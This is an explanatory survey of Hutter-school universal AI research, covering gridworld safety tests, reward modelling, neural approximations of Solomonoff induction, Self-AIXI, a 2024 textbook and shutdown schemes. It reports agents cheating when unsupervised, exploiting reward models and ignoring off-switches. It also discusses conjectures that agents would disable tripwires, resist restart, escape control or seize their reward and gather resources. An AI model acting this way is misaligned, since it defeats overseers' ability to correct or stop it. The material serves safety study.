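*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the worlds, gives figures for two of these temptations. In the supervisor world, taking the shortcut when the supervisor is absent earns a visible reward of 47 but a hidden score of only 17, while the longer route earns 41 on both. An agent that cheats only when unsupervised therefore averages a reward of 44 and a score of 29. In the side-effects world, pushing the box into a corner earns a reward of 45 and a score of 35, while the careful route earns 43 on both.

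The agents predictably failed the first five tests, since they had no information about the hidden score. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that this might seem unfair, but replied that designers will make mistakes in real reward functions too. An agent that copes badly with a moving bridge has a reason to improve, because it would earn more reward, whereas an agent with a faulty reward function has no such reason. The researchers concluded that badly specified rewards probably deserved a higher priority in safety research.

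The off-switch and whisky worlds show that the same property can help with one safety problem and hurt with another. As Orseau and Armstrong's theory had predicted, Rainbow ignored the off-switch because, like Q-learning, it learns the value of acting as well as possible in future. The team had to make sure it learned from the forced action rather than the one it had intended. The same way of learning led it to drink the whisky, because it valued the gold as if it could still walk straight there afterwards. A version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update rule took its future clumsiness into account and avoided the whisky.

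Several of the worlds are experiments based on ideas from Hutter's circle. The tomato world, suggested by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, is a version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The whisky world draws on the work on self-modification by Orseau, Ring and Everitt, but its agent has to learn the effects of a change from experience. The paper also recommends Everitt's idea of learning a state's reward from a source other than the state itself. Other worlds came from outside the circle. The boat race is a simplified copy of Clark and Amodei's example, and researchers at MIRI helped design the supervisor world. The agents were standard deep learning systems.

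A general solution would have to work in worlds its designers had never seen. Leike and colleagues warned that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that none exists. The agents of 2017 are long obsolete, but the worlds have since been used to test language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) returns to them. In the 2026 experiments on danger signals, the agent gets the layout and rules with no mention of safety, so it has to learn from experience what is dangerous.

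### Reward modelling as a research programme

If a reward model could learn the hidden score, badly specified rewards would no longer be a problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a long-term research programme based on this idea. The programme separates learning what the user wants from learning how to achieve it. It assumes that machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

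The second assumption has good support in some areas of mathematics. Finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can take an extremely long time, but checking a proposed route is quick. The assumption fails for a yes-or-no question, where judging the answer can be as hard as finding it. Leike and colleagues wrote that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

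For results too complicated for a person to judge unaided, they proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people first train an agent on a simpler task and then use it to help them judge results on the next one. For example, a user training an agent to write a fantasy novel could get help judging it from other agents, also trained with reward modelling, that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the development of the characters.

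The scheme depends on the helpers covering everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the plot makes sense, the novelist has no reason to ensure that it does. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent divide up the evaluation and another look for gaps. They left open whether mistakes would accumulate from one stage to the next. If each stage preserved 95 per cent of the accuracy of the one before, ten stages would leave about 60 per cent, so the scheme would need some way to correct errors as it went along.

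A more immediate danger was that an agent would exploit mistakes in its reward model. In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and others froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The agent's score according to the model rose while its real score collapsed. Across nine games, the learned reward followed the real one closely in some, such as *BeamRider* and *Hero*, and poorly in others, such as *Breakout* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Leike and colleagues called such exploitation possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling. They recommended continuing to collect feedback during training and searching deliberately for flaws in the model. They also recommended blocking some actions outright, because an agent might accept even a large penalty for a larger reward later.

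They also considered how much feedback the programme might need. They estimated that annotating every film longer than 40 minutes on the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours, would cost around $50 million.

The paper draws more on the Canberra theory than the preference experiments did. Its agents choose actions based on their whole history, as Hutter's do. Its distinction between exploiting a badly written reward and tampering with the reward process comes partly from Everitt and Hutter. It also uses the idea, from Everitt's thesis, that an agent should judge future outcomes by its current reward model, which removes the incentive to change that model. The other main ideas came from outside the Canberra group. Recursive reward modelling is a form of Christiano's iterated amplification, the comparison with hard mathematical problems came from Geoffrey Irving and others, and the practical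 methods came from deep learning.

An agent with a perfect reward model may still behave badly because it never learns the best policy. Leike and colleagues called this problem the reward–result gap. As proof that even an ideal Bayesian agent can have it, they cited Orseau's work on AIXI's failure to explore and Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper on bad priors.

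## Universal prediction with neural networks, 2019–2026

In 2019, the year Hutter joined DeepMind, Pedro Ortega, Veness, Legg and others there described a link between neural networks and the Bayes mixtures of Hutter's theory. Suppose a network has to predict 100 flips of one coin, then 100 flips of another with a different bias, and so on through a great many coins. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. If every bias is equally common, the best possible predictor gives heads a probability of

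(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

which is 7/8 after six heads in a row. This is also what a Bayes mixture over all the coins predicts. A network that trains successfully comes very close to it. The network can then adapt to a new coin without any change to its weights, because the flips it has read alter its internal state. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call training on many different sources meta-learning.

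Solomonoff's predictor would be ideal if the data could come from any computable source, with simpler sources weighted more heavily. Hutter, Veness, Orseau and Catt worked with DeepMind's deep learning researchers to study how closely real neural networks could approximate it.

### A predictor is a compressor

During training, each symbol adds −log₂ p to the network's loss, where p is the probability the network gave it. Storing the symbol takes the same number of bits. Three symbols with probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛ take 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 in all, while a symbol with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits.

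A symbol can take less than one bit because arithmetic coding turns the whole message into a single number. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the word "AIXI". The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the part from 0 to 0.45. The model then gives I a probability of 0.6, so the coder keeps the part from 0.09 to 0.36, which is 0.6 times as long. After two more letters, the coder outputs 0101010, the binary digits of a number inside the final interval. Anyone with the same model can retrace the steps and recover the word. For any message, the output is less than two bits longer than the sum of −log₂ p over its symbols, where p is the probability the model gives each symbol.

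Training a language model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text. A compressor can also be used to predict text. If adding "u" to a text makes the compressed file 1 bit longer and adding "x" makes it 5 bits longer, then "u" has an implied probability 16 times that of "x".

Solomonoff's guarantee means that if a predictor's program is 1,000 bits long, the universal mixture needs at most 1,000 bits more than that predictor to encode the same data, however much data there is.

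### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind language models trained mainly on text, on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale image patches from ImageNet, and recorded speech. The models read the data in 2,048-byte pieces. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, and the last column adds the size of the model. The first four rows are standard compression programs, which processed each file whole.

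| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Images, with the model counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 70.7 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 57.9 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 58.5 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 61.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 216.5 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 262.2 |
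| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,048.0 |

The paper's abstract gives better figures for the largest model, 43.4 per cent on images and 16.4 per cent on speech, than its results table. By either set of figures, a model trained mainly on text compressed images better than PNG. Delétang and colleagues thought it unlikely, though possible, that the model's training text contained encoded images. They attributed the result to in-context learning, since compression improved as the model read further into each piece. The small Transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images.

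The comparison reverses when the model's own size is included, because Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, which is 140 times the size of the data. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla would have to compress about 1.3 terabytes of image patches before the compressed data and the model together were smaller than PNG's output. For any given amount of data there is a best model size, and Delétang and colleagues found that models larger than this increased the total size.

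Whether to count the parameters depends on the question. The adjusted figure, which counts them, corresponds to Hutter's theory, because Kolmogorov complexity includes everything needed to reproduce the data. The raw figure measures how well a trained model predicts, and later researchers have mostly used it. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges that, strictly speaking, the parameters should be counted, but compares pretrained models without them. According to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), compression now also serves as a diagnostic that correlates with performance on other tasks, and as a guide to selecting training data.

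In a third method, the sender and the receiver use the same training script to train identical networks on the data as they go. The sender doesn't have to send the parameters, so only the script adds to the total. This compresses better with very large networks, but both sides have to do the training.

The experiment showed that broad training on text produces a predictor that adapts to quite different data. It did not test the equivalence of prediction and compression, which is a theorem.

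### Which networks learn the rule

A universal predictor would have to learn a rule from short examples and keep applying it to longer ones. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 networks to see which could do this. They trained each network on one of 15 tasks, with inputs of up to 40 symbols, and tested it on inputs of 41 to 500.

The hierarchy, which Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956, sorts problems by the kind of memory they require. Checking whether a string has an odd number of 1s takes a single bit of memory, however long the string is. Reversing a string takes a stack, a pile from which only the top item is accessible. Writing a string out twice takes a tape whose entries are all accessible.

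The researchers compared recurrent networks (RNNs), LSTMs and Transformers. RNNs read one symbol at a time and update an internal state, LSTMs are recurrent networks that can also count, and Transformers are the design behind large language models. The researchers also gave some recurrent networks a stack or a tape. The table shows the percentage of correct output symbols on the longer inputs for five of the tasks, in the best of ten training runs. Guessing scores 20 per cent on sorting and 50 per cent on the other tasks.

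| Task | RNN | LSTM | Transformer | RNN with stack | RNN with tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of 1s | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Write a string twice | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Multiply binary numbers | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Sort symbols | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

A task counted as solved if a network scored at least 90 per cent. The networks with a tape solved 11 of the 15 tasks, those with a stack 7, LSTMs 5, plain RNNs 4 and Transformers 2. The successful networks often seemed to have found the right algorithm. To reverse a string, the network with a stack pushed each symbol onto the stack until the input ended, then popped them off one by one.

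The failures usually persisted with more training data, even in networks that fitted the short examples perfectly. Delétang and colleagues suspected that Transformers failed because of the numbers that mark each symbol's position, which take unfamiliar values in longer inputs. They tried five ways of marking position, and none solved the problem.

Mathematicians had already proved that RNNs and Transformers can compute anything a Turing machine can, given unlimited steps and numerical precision. In their 2022 experiments, Delétang and colleagues measured what networks learn in practice through gradient-based training, which was much less. They tested network designs against the theory of computation and used Solomonoff's theory only as background. They suggested that scaling up might have hard limits. However, their networks had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, so the result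 doesn't carry over directly to later language models, which can write them out.

### Training on random programs

Solomonoff's prior is incomputable, but sampling from it is easy in principle. A program's weight is its chance of arising from coin flips, so one can sample from the prior by feeding random bits to a universal machine and recording its output.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues used this idea to produce training data in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They wrote their random programs in a seven-instruction language, adapted from an existing minimal language so that every program would be valid. Since some programs never stop, the team ended each run after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols. Most random programs print nothing interesting, so the team also changed the odds to favour those that do, which increased the yield 137-fold. They proved that, under mild conditions,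 the resulting mixture is still universal as long as every program keeps some chance of being drawn.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also proved that training on such data leads to Solomonoff's predictor in the limit. The proof assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent that predictor, and a training method that finds it. They call the last two assumptions unrealistic.

The researchers trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, on three kinds of data. One kind was generated by random prediction trees like those in Veness's 2009 agent. Context tree weighting gives the exact Bayes mixture for these trees, so the researchers could compare a network with this ideal. On sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training, the largest Transformer matched the ideal and the largest LSTM came close. This is the paper's best evidence that a network can learn to behave like a mixture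 over programs, although the programs were of a very simple kind. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

For the random programs, there was no exact ideal to compare with, so Grau-Moya and colleagues worked out how many bits it would take to write down a shortened version of the program behind each sequence. Every kind of network used fewer bits than that. This is an achievement, because the networks weren't given the program, but the standard is loose enough that a network can beat it and still be well short of the ideal. If eight programs of equal length print the same sequence, for example, Solomonoff's mixture adds up their weights and needs 3 bits fewer than the length of any one of them.

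Training on random programs also helped with other data. Transformers trained this way did somewhat better than random guessing on the 15 tasks of the 2022 study, and LSTMs gained the most on the prediction trees. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that in-context learning in large language models might be a sign that the models roughly approximate Solomonoff's predictor. They also pointed out that books and conversations resemble the tasks people care about far more than the output of random programs does.

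*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a more basic objection by Tom Sterkenburg, who argued in 2018 that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor. The 2026 paper describes an ideal method for learning a universal prior from such data, which is also incomputable.

### What an approximation loses

Solomonoff's error bound applies to the exact mixture, and a trained network only comes near it. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much of the bound survives. They considered a predictor whose total expected loss is at most η bits above the mixture's. In an environment with prior weight w, the exact mixture's total squared error is of the order of log₂(1/w), but the approximate predictor's can be of the order of

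log₂(1/w) + η/w

For a weight of 2^(−20) and an η of 0.01 bits, the first term is 20 and the second is about 10,500.

The approximate predictor's failures come from openings that are rare in training. Suppose the mixture gives some opening sequence a probability of 2^(−20), and the predictor guesses at random for 10,000 steps after it. This adds less than 0.01 bits to the expected loss, because the opening almost never occurs. But in an environment that always begins with that sequence, the predictor always makes those 10,000 random guesses.

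The extra error, averaged over all environments by prior weight, is only of order η. A model can therefore score well on a broad benchmark and badly on a rare task, and Li and Teng take this as a reason to add training data for uncommon but important tasks. Their lower bound concerns the worst predictor with a given loss and doesn't show that training tends to produce such a predictor.

### What a prompt can do

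Prompts work through in-context learning, so the Bayesian account has consequences for them. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, including Orseau and Hutter, asked when a prompt can turn a trained network into the best possible predictor for a new task (*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, 2025).

The researchers started with networks trained on coins of every bias, and the new task was to predict a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time. After a prompt of 1,000 flips with 200 heads, the ideal coin predictor would put the chance of heads at 201/1,002, or about 0.2, and later flips would barely change that estimate. Six flips are too few, since one head gives 2/8 and no heads gives 1/8. In the experiments, even the best six-flip prompt fell short of optimal. The optimum was reached with a "soft" prompt, which consists of six lists of numbers that the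 researchers tuned directly and that match no actual symbol.

In the second task, the coin lands heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time, and the two biases are equally likely. After ten heads in a row, the best predictor gives heads a probability of about 0.8, because no coin in this task is more biased towards heads. The network trained on every bias gives about 11/12. Adding flips to the prompt concentrates its estimate on a single bias, but can't restrict it to the two possible ones. The theory therefore implies that no prompt made of flips can make the network match the best predictor. Soft prompts, which the theory doesn't cover, also failed, even with 25 lists of numbers. Several methods that changed the network's weights succeeded.

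This tested the Bayesian account, though only on coin flips and without a universal prior. Soft prompts also made an untrained Transformer predict almost optimally for about 50 flips. That finding remained unexplained, because an account based on what a network learned in training can't explain it.

### Replacing planning with self-prediction

Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau-Moya, Hutter and others presented in 2023, is an agent that predicts its own behaviour. AIXI works out the best action at every future step, whereas Self-AIXI searches for the best action only at the current step. It keeps a second Bayes mixture, over policies, and updates it on its past actions. It values each possible action by assuming that it will afterwards behave as this mixture predicts, then takes the action with the highest value. That action becomes new data about itself, so if its choices improve on its predictions,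 the predictions improve as well, and so do its next choices.

For example, suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.6 now, or wait and then choose between rewards of 1 and 0. AIXI calculates that it would choose 1, so it waits. A Self-AIXI agent that predicts only a 50 per cent chance that it will choose 1 values waiting at 0.5 and takes the 0.6. If it waited, it would choose 1 and learn something about its own behaviour, but it may never wait.

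According to Hutter, the paper shows that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and has the highest Legg–Hutter intelligence. The convergence depends on assumptions that rule out cases like this one. The true environment must be in the agent's class of environments, and the agent's predictions about itself must become accurate even for situations it seldom reaches. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) notes that the agent must still explore enough to learn a correct model of the world.

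Following a criticism Wyeth made in 2025, *A Model-Free Universal AI* goes further and calls some of the proof's assumptions unjustified. It suggests having the agent choose at random with a small fixed probability τ. With two actions and a τ of 0.1, the agent takes the one it thinks best 95 per cent of the time. In the example, it would sometimes wait, and so discover that it chooses well. The paper proves that this version eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best value. The agent never stops acting at random, however, so it will eventually jump off a cliff if it keeps coming back to one.

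Wyeth and colleagues think that self-prediction may describe human planning too, since people make plans without knowing for certain what they will later do.

### Agents that belong to the world they predict

Self-AIXI has one mixture for itself and another for its environment, so it cannot use its own actions as evidence of how other agents will act. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combined the two mixtures. Each of its agent's hypotheses is a whole "universe" that predicts both the agent's actions and everything it observes. Most of the team worked in another research group at Google, and Hutter was a co-author.

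The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. In standard game theory, the rational choice is to defect. Let m be the probability the agent assigns to the other player making the same choice as it does. Cooperating is then worth 3m and defecting is worth m + 5(1 − m), so the agent cooperates if m is more than 5/7. It therefore cooperates with an exact copy of itself, since m is then 1.

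This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory because the agent treats its choice as evidence about what the other player will do. Under causal decision theory, the more orthodox view, the argument fails because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent that is part of the world it predicts has good reason to use such evidence.

They also argue that an agent with a universal prior starts out expecting other agents to resemble it. If the agent's program is 1,000 bits long, a universe with two copies of it takes only a few more bits to describe than a universe with one. A universe with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 1,000 more bits, which makes it less probable by a factor of about 2^1000.

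The agent's predictions can become accurate only if its class of universes includes the real one, which contains the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues meet this condition with the reflective oracles that Leike and others had used for games between agents. They prove that such agents come close to an equilibrium in which each responds best to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. But those beliefs can be wrong about choices no agent makes, so the agents may miss a better outcome.

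The theory assumes ideal Bayesian agents, but Meulemans and colleagues see a similarity to AI agents built on language models, which predict both actions and observations. They note that developers usually treat the pretrained model as a starting point for reinforcement learning and don't use its predictions to plan for how other agents will change.

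## The 2024 textbook and the research around it

In May 2024 Chapman & Hall published *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), a textbook that collects much of the Canberra group's work. It began as part of Catt's doctorate. In his thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) lists the book among the major projects and credits himself with a major contribution to every chapter. The book was too long to include, so he included an adapted version of its first chapter.

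The rest of the thesis consists of six papers. In one, Catt and Michael Norrish used proof-checking software to verify the basic theorems about Kolmogorov complexity, including the theorem that no program can compute it. Another gives a method for encoding any set of actions, such as chess moves or the controls of a car, as strings of bits. A third shows that a Bayesian agent can often learn just as well when every reward is either 0 or 1. Two more are the papers on Inq and Mentee, to which Catt mainly contributed the experiments.

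The book also drew on years of teaching. Hutter gave his course in Canberra from 2010 to 2019 and prepared nearly 400 slides for it. Catt lectured on advanced AI there, and Quarel worked for two years as a full-time tutor before starting his doctorate. The three wrote for students near the end of an undergraduate degree. A long second chapter covers the mathematics these students need, from probability and information theory to computability. The book has exercises, pseudo-code and links to working programs in Java and C.

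### A prequel and a sequel

Hutter's earlier book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), moves from Kolmogorov complexity through prediction to AIXI and AIXItl in eight chapters and 300 pages. He wrote it partly to interest AI researchers in algorithmic information theory, and he offered prizes of 50 to 500 euros for solving some of its open problems. He has marked only one of these as solved, a question about predicting selected bits of a sequence, which Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane answered in 2011. The largest prize is for progress on how quickly AIXI learns to do well.

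Hutter and colleagues call the 2024 book a prequel because it teaches the prerequisites gently, and a sequel because it covers twenty years of progress. It has 516 pages and sixteen chapters in six parts. The first part is introductory, and the others cover prediction, universal agents, approximations, alternative approaches, and safety and philosophy. Two chapters cover context tree weighting and its variants. The optimality of universal agents, variants of AIXI, and games between agents get one chapter each, as do Veness's agent and feature reinforcement learning, which are both newer than the 2005 book.

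Catt's notes on further reading also cover some results outside the group's main line of work. In 2011 Legg and Veness estimated Legg–Hutter intelligence by sampling random programs in a language with eight symbols, which let them compare Veness's agent with Q-learning. Alexander and Hutter showed in 2021 that if rewards can range from −1 to 1, the measure is symmetric about zero, so building the least intelligent agent is about as hard as building the most intelligent one.

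None of the sixteen chapters is devoted to neural networks, although Hutter and Catt were both studying them at DeepMind by the time the book came out. There is also no chapter on agents that are part of their own environment.

In his version of the introduction, Catt writes that AIXI will eventually act as well as the best agent for any environment in its class, which is more than anyone had proved. His reading notes, which come shortly afterwards, are more reliable. They cite Orseau's 2010 disproof and the paper in which Leike and Hutter showed how much depends on the choice of universal machine.

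### From the digits of pi to a working agent

Catt introduces prediction with the sequence 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9. The next digit is 2 whether these are the digits of π or of 355/113. The digit after that is 6 in π and 9 in the fraction. Solomonoff's predictor, which gives more weight to simpler explanations, assigns a high probability to 2 and then divides most of its probability between 6 and 9.

No computer can run this predictor, so the book turns to context tree weighting, which predicts from only the most recent symbols. The opening example shows the limits of this method. A context-tree predictor can learn 355/113, because its decimals repeat every 112 digits and any three in a row determine the next. It could not learn π, as Solomonoff's predictor does, because π's recent digits don't help predict the next one, as far as anyone can tell. A later chapter covers context tree switching, which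 works better on data whose pattern changes abruptly, such as a file that switches from text to an image.

The book moves from prediction to action and AIXI, and then to agents that a computer can run. The first of these agents assumes that only the latest observation and action matter, and the second is Veness's. Catt also describes compress and control, a method that learns how much reward to expect without modeling the environment.

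In his thesis statement, Catt argues that improving such approximations will eventually lead to practical artificial general intelligence. The evidence for this was weak, because the direct approximations had mastered only small games and mazes, and the much more capable systems of the time came from deep learning.

### Safety in the textbook

The last two chapters cover safety and philosophy. Catt introduces safety by comparing advanced AI with nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. A bomb left alone won't go off, and a virus doesn't plan how to escape a quarantine, but an intelligent machine might try to defeat the precautions against it. People learned the dangers of asbestos and leaded petrol from the harm these materials did, and Catt thinks learning this way would be too dangerous with a superintelligent machine.

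He gives examples of simple goals that fail. A machine told to maximise happiness might forcibly stimulate people's brains, and one told to remove all suffering might kill everything that can suffer. He proposes using AIXI to model how a very capable agent would behave, and looking for solutions in that model. The philosophical questions include whether people should give such machines rights.

The theorems don't fully support the warnings. Catt writes that a misaligned superintelligence will quickly become the dominant force in the world, and that nobody will be able to change its goal once it has escaped. Everitt and colleagues had proved that one kind of agent keeps its goals, but only if it plans perfectly and judges the future by its current goals. The theory doesn't show how quickly an agent could gain power over people.

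### How readers received it

The publisher printed four endorsements, which are advertising rather than independent reviews. Two come from people with close ties to Hutter. Legg was his student, and Schmidhuber led the group at IDSIA when Hutter devised AIXI. The other two are from Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville and Alan Dix of Swansea University, who expected the book to be useful for research, advanced practice and teaching at the right level.

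The most detailed online comments from a reader came from a researcher who was already writing papers with Hutter. He found the new book much more readable than the 2005 one, with fewer dry convergence results, although some definitions were less detailed. An outside reviewer had assessed the 2005 book in April of that year. In *Universal artificial intelligence* (2005), he called the book strictly mathematical and found that it succeeded as far as he could check. He thought it settled the matter for mathematicians but not for pragmatists.

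### Hutter's talk on superintelligence

In a 2024 keynote talk, Hutter summarised the safety research based on AIXI. According to the transcript in *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, he defined a superintelligence as a system as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. He said AIXI was possibly still the only model of such a system precise enough to study rigorously. He also said nobody had found a flaw in his definition of intelligence, but his own paper with Leike had shown that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of universal machine.

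Several of the remedies he described limit an agent's goals or the risks it takes. A pessimistic agent judges an action by the worst outcome it considers plausible and leaves risky decisions to a mentor. An unambitious agent optimizes only for the current episode, which ends when its operator opens the door. It has no reason to seek power in the outside world, because any gains would come after the episode ends.

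Hutter also returned to the idea of keeping all rewards negative, so that an agent would shut itself down once it was powerful enough. He preferred this to an explicit tripwire, which the agent might disable. But people who built an agent to do a job may want to restart it, so an agent that wants to stop for good may first try to take away their ability to do so.

Hutter invited doctoral students to prove or disprove a conjecture that an agent which has seized control of its reward would still protect itself and acquire resources. A reader of the transcript guessed the opposite, that such an agent would also change its reward system until it needed almost no resources, and would then do nothing else. Hutter's side has some support from Ring and Orseau, who had shown that, in a simple case, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box acts only to preserve its own code. But they assumed that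 the agent couldn't redesign itself to need fewer resources, and the reader's guess depends on it doing so.

### A community without a laboratory

The Australian National University stopped hiring researchers to work on the theory after Hutter left for DeepMind in 2019. On 28 July 2025, *AIT&ML Community Hub (live now)* (Hutter, 2025) announced a website for people interested in Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Two days later, a free symposium on algorithmic information theory and machine learning opened at Imperial College London, the second in a series that began at the Alan Turing Institute in 2022.

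According to the launch post, *launching new aixi research community website reading group*, more students were asking Hutter for supervision than he could take on. The site's organisers wanted to connect them with other senior researchers, hold regular meetings between conferences and perhaps fund some independent work. Boumediene Hamzi, one of the symposium's organisers, planned a reading group on the 2024 textbook. The site could do some of what the Canberra group had done for students, but it could not offer degrees or regular salaries.

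### The embeddedness objection

Wyeth, who helped extend the grain of truth results in 2025, is a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Ming Li, co-author of a standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, supervises him, and Hutter also advises him. Wyeth used a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to work on one of the most common criticisms of AIXI, that it treats itself as outside the world.

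In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. A real machine runs on hardware inside the world it acts on, where the laws of physics govern its computations and people can alter or unplug it. AIXI assumes that nothing in its environment can change how it chooses actions. It can't correct this assumption by learning, because no environment in its class contains AIXI.

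The most direct repair is to treat actions and percepts as a single sequence and predict all of it with Solomonoff's mixture. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but nobody had proved it. The resulting agent, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it considers two universes equally likely, one in which it goes left 90 per cent of the time and one in which it goes left 10 per cent. After going left, it gives the first a probability of 0.9. The action alone would not change ordinary AIXI's probabilities.

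To show how this can go wrong, Wyeth and Hutter used an environment that copies the agent's last action, so that 0 produces 0 and 1 produces 1. If AIXI's mixture gives this environment a weight of 1/1,000, the probability the mixture assigns to the whole sequence of percepts never falls below 1/1,000, however long the sequence. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of actions, the joint mixture keeps failing to predict this simple pattern, and its probability for the correct percepts falls to zero.

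The proof comes from the 2011 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that solved Hutter's prize problem. They also showed that the predictor does learn such patterns if its probabilities are rescaled at every step to sum to one. Wyeth and Hutter used this result to show that, with rescaling, the joint mixture learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes.

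Together, the two results show that the joint mixture fails because it leaves some of its probability unassigned, not because it comes to expect the wrong percept. Some probability is missing because some of the mixture's programs stop producing output. For example, the mixture might give the right percept a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.001, leaving 0.399 unassigned. Rescaling raises the 0.6 to 0.998.

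The negative result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling also works for random environments, but the question is open. The theorems concern only prediction, so they don't cover an agent being damaged or reprogrammed, which is a large part of what critics mean by embeddedness.

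Meulemans and colleagues add that joint AIXI probably falls outside the class of processes that its own mixture covers, so even in a simple environment it may have no hypothesis for its history. Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI built on reflective oracles, which can include itself among its hypotheses. Its main limitation is that it has unlimited computing power and so gains nothing from a faster program. It's therefore unclear what researchers could learn from it about machines that improve themselves.

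### Missing probability as ignorance

A second paper, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), also discusses missing probability. Martin and colleagues had interpreted it as the chance that the agent dies, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two are the same. A program that stops predicting may just be a bad hypothesis, and no algorithm can remove all such programs from the mixture in advance. Wyeth and Hutter suggest interpreting the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next.

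If an environment gives one outcome a probability of 0.5 and the only other outcome 0.4, the first outcome's probability is between 0.5 and 0.6. The agent considers the set of all distributions that fit these limits, called a credal set. To choose an action, it needs a single value for each policy. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a kind of average for probabilities that don't sum to 1, which here equals the lowest expected value under any distribution in the set.

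In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a safe action pays 1 and a risky action pays 2, but each time the agent takes the risky action, the environment has a ½ probability of stopping before it pays. The rewards are weighted ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The table gives the value of always taking each action, first with these rewards and then with 1 subtracted from both. Wyeth and Hutter calculated the first two values in the top row, and the others follow from their definitions.

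| Missing probability means | Safe, pays 1 | Risky, pays 2 | Safe, pays 0 | Risky, pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

If stopping means death, the agent receives nothing afterwards and prefers the safe action. If stopping means ignorance, the agent expects at worst the lowest possible reward, 1 per step, and prefers the risky action. Subtracting 1 from every reward reverses the first agent's choice but not the second's. The second agent always assumes a reward at every future step, so the subtraction lowers the value of all its options equally.

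For an agent whose lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings give the same values, since the worst that can follow is a reward of 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter proved this in general, so their proposal does not change AIXI with its usual rewards from 0 to 1. It makes a great difference to the agent with negative rewards from Hutter's talk. If rewards run from −1 to 0, death is worth 0, the highest possible value. Under pessimistic ignorance, missing probability is worth −1 at every later step, the lowest possible value, so the agent no longer has a reason to seek it. The shutdown scheme therefore depends on the agent treating missing probability as death.

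The paper also replaces AIXI's rewards with a utility that designers assign to each possible history. The utility function has to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future make little difference to it. Without this condition there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t with no discounting. Waiting one more step always earns more, but never pressing earns nothing, so no policy is best.

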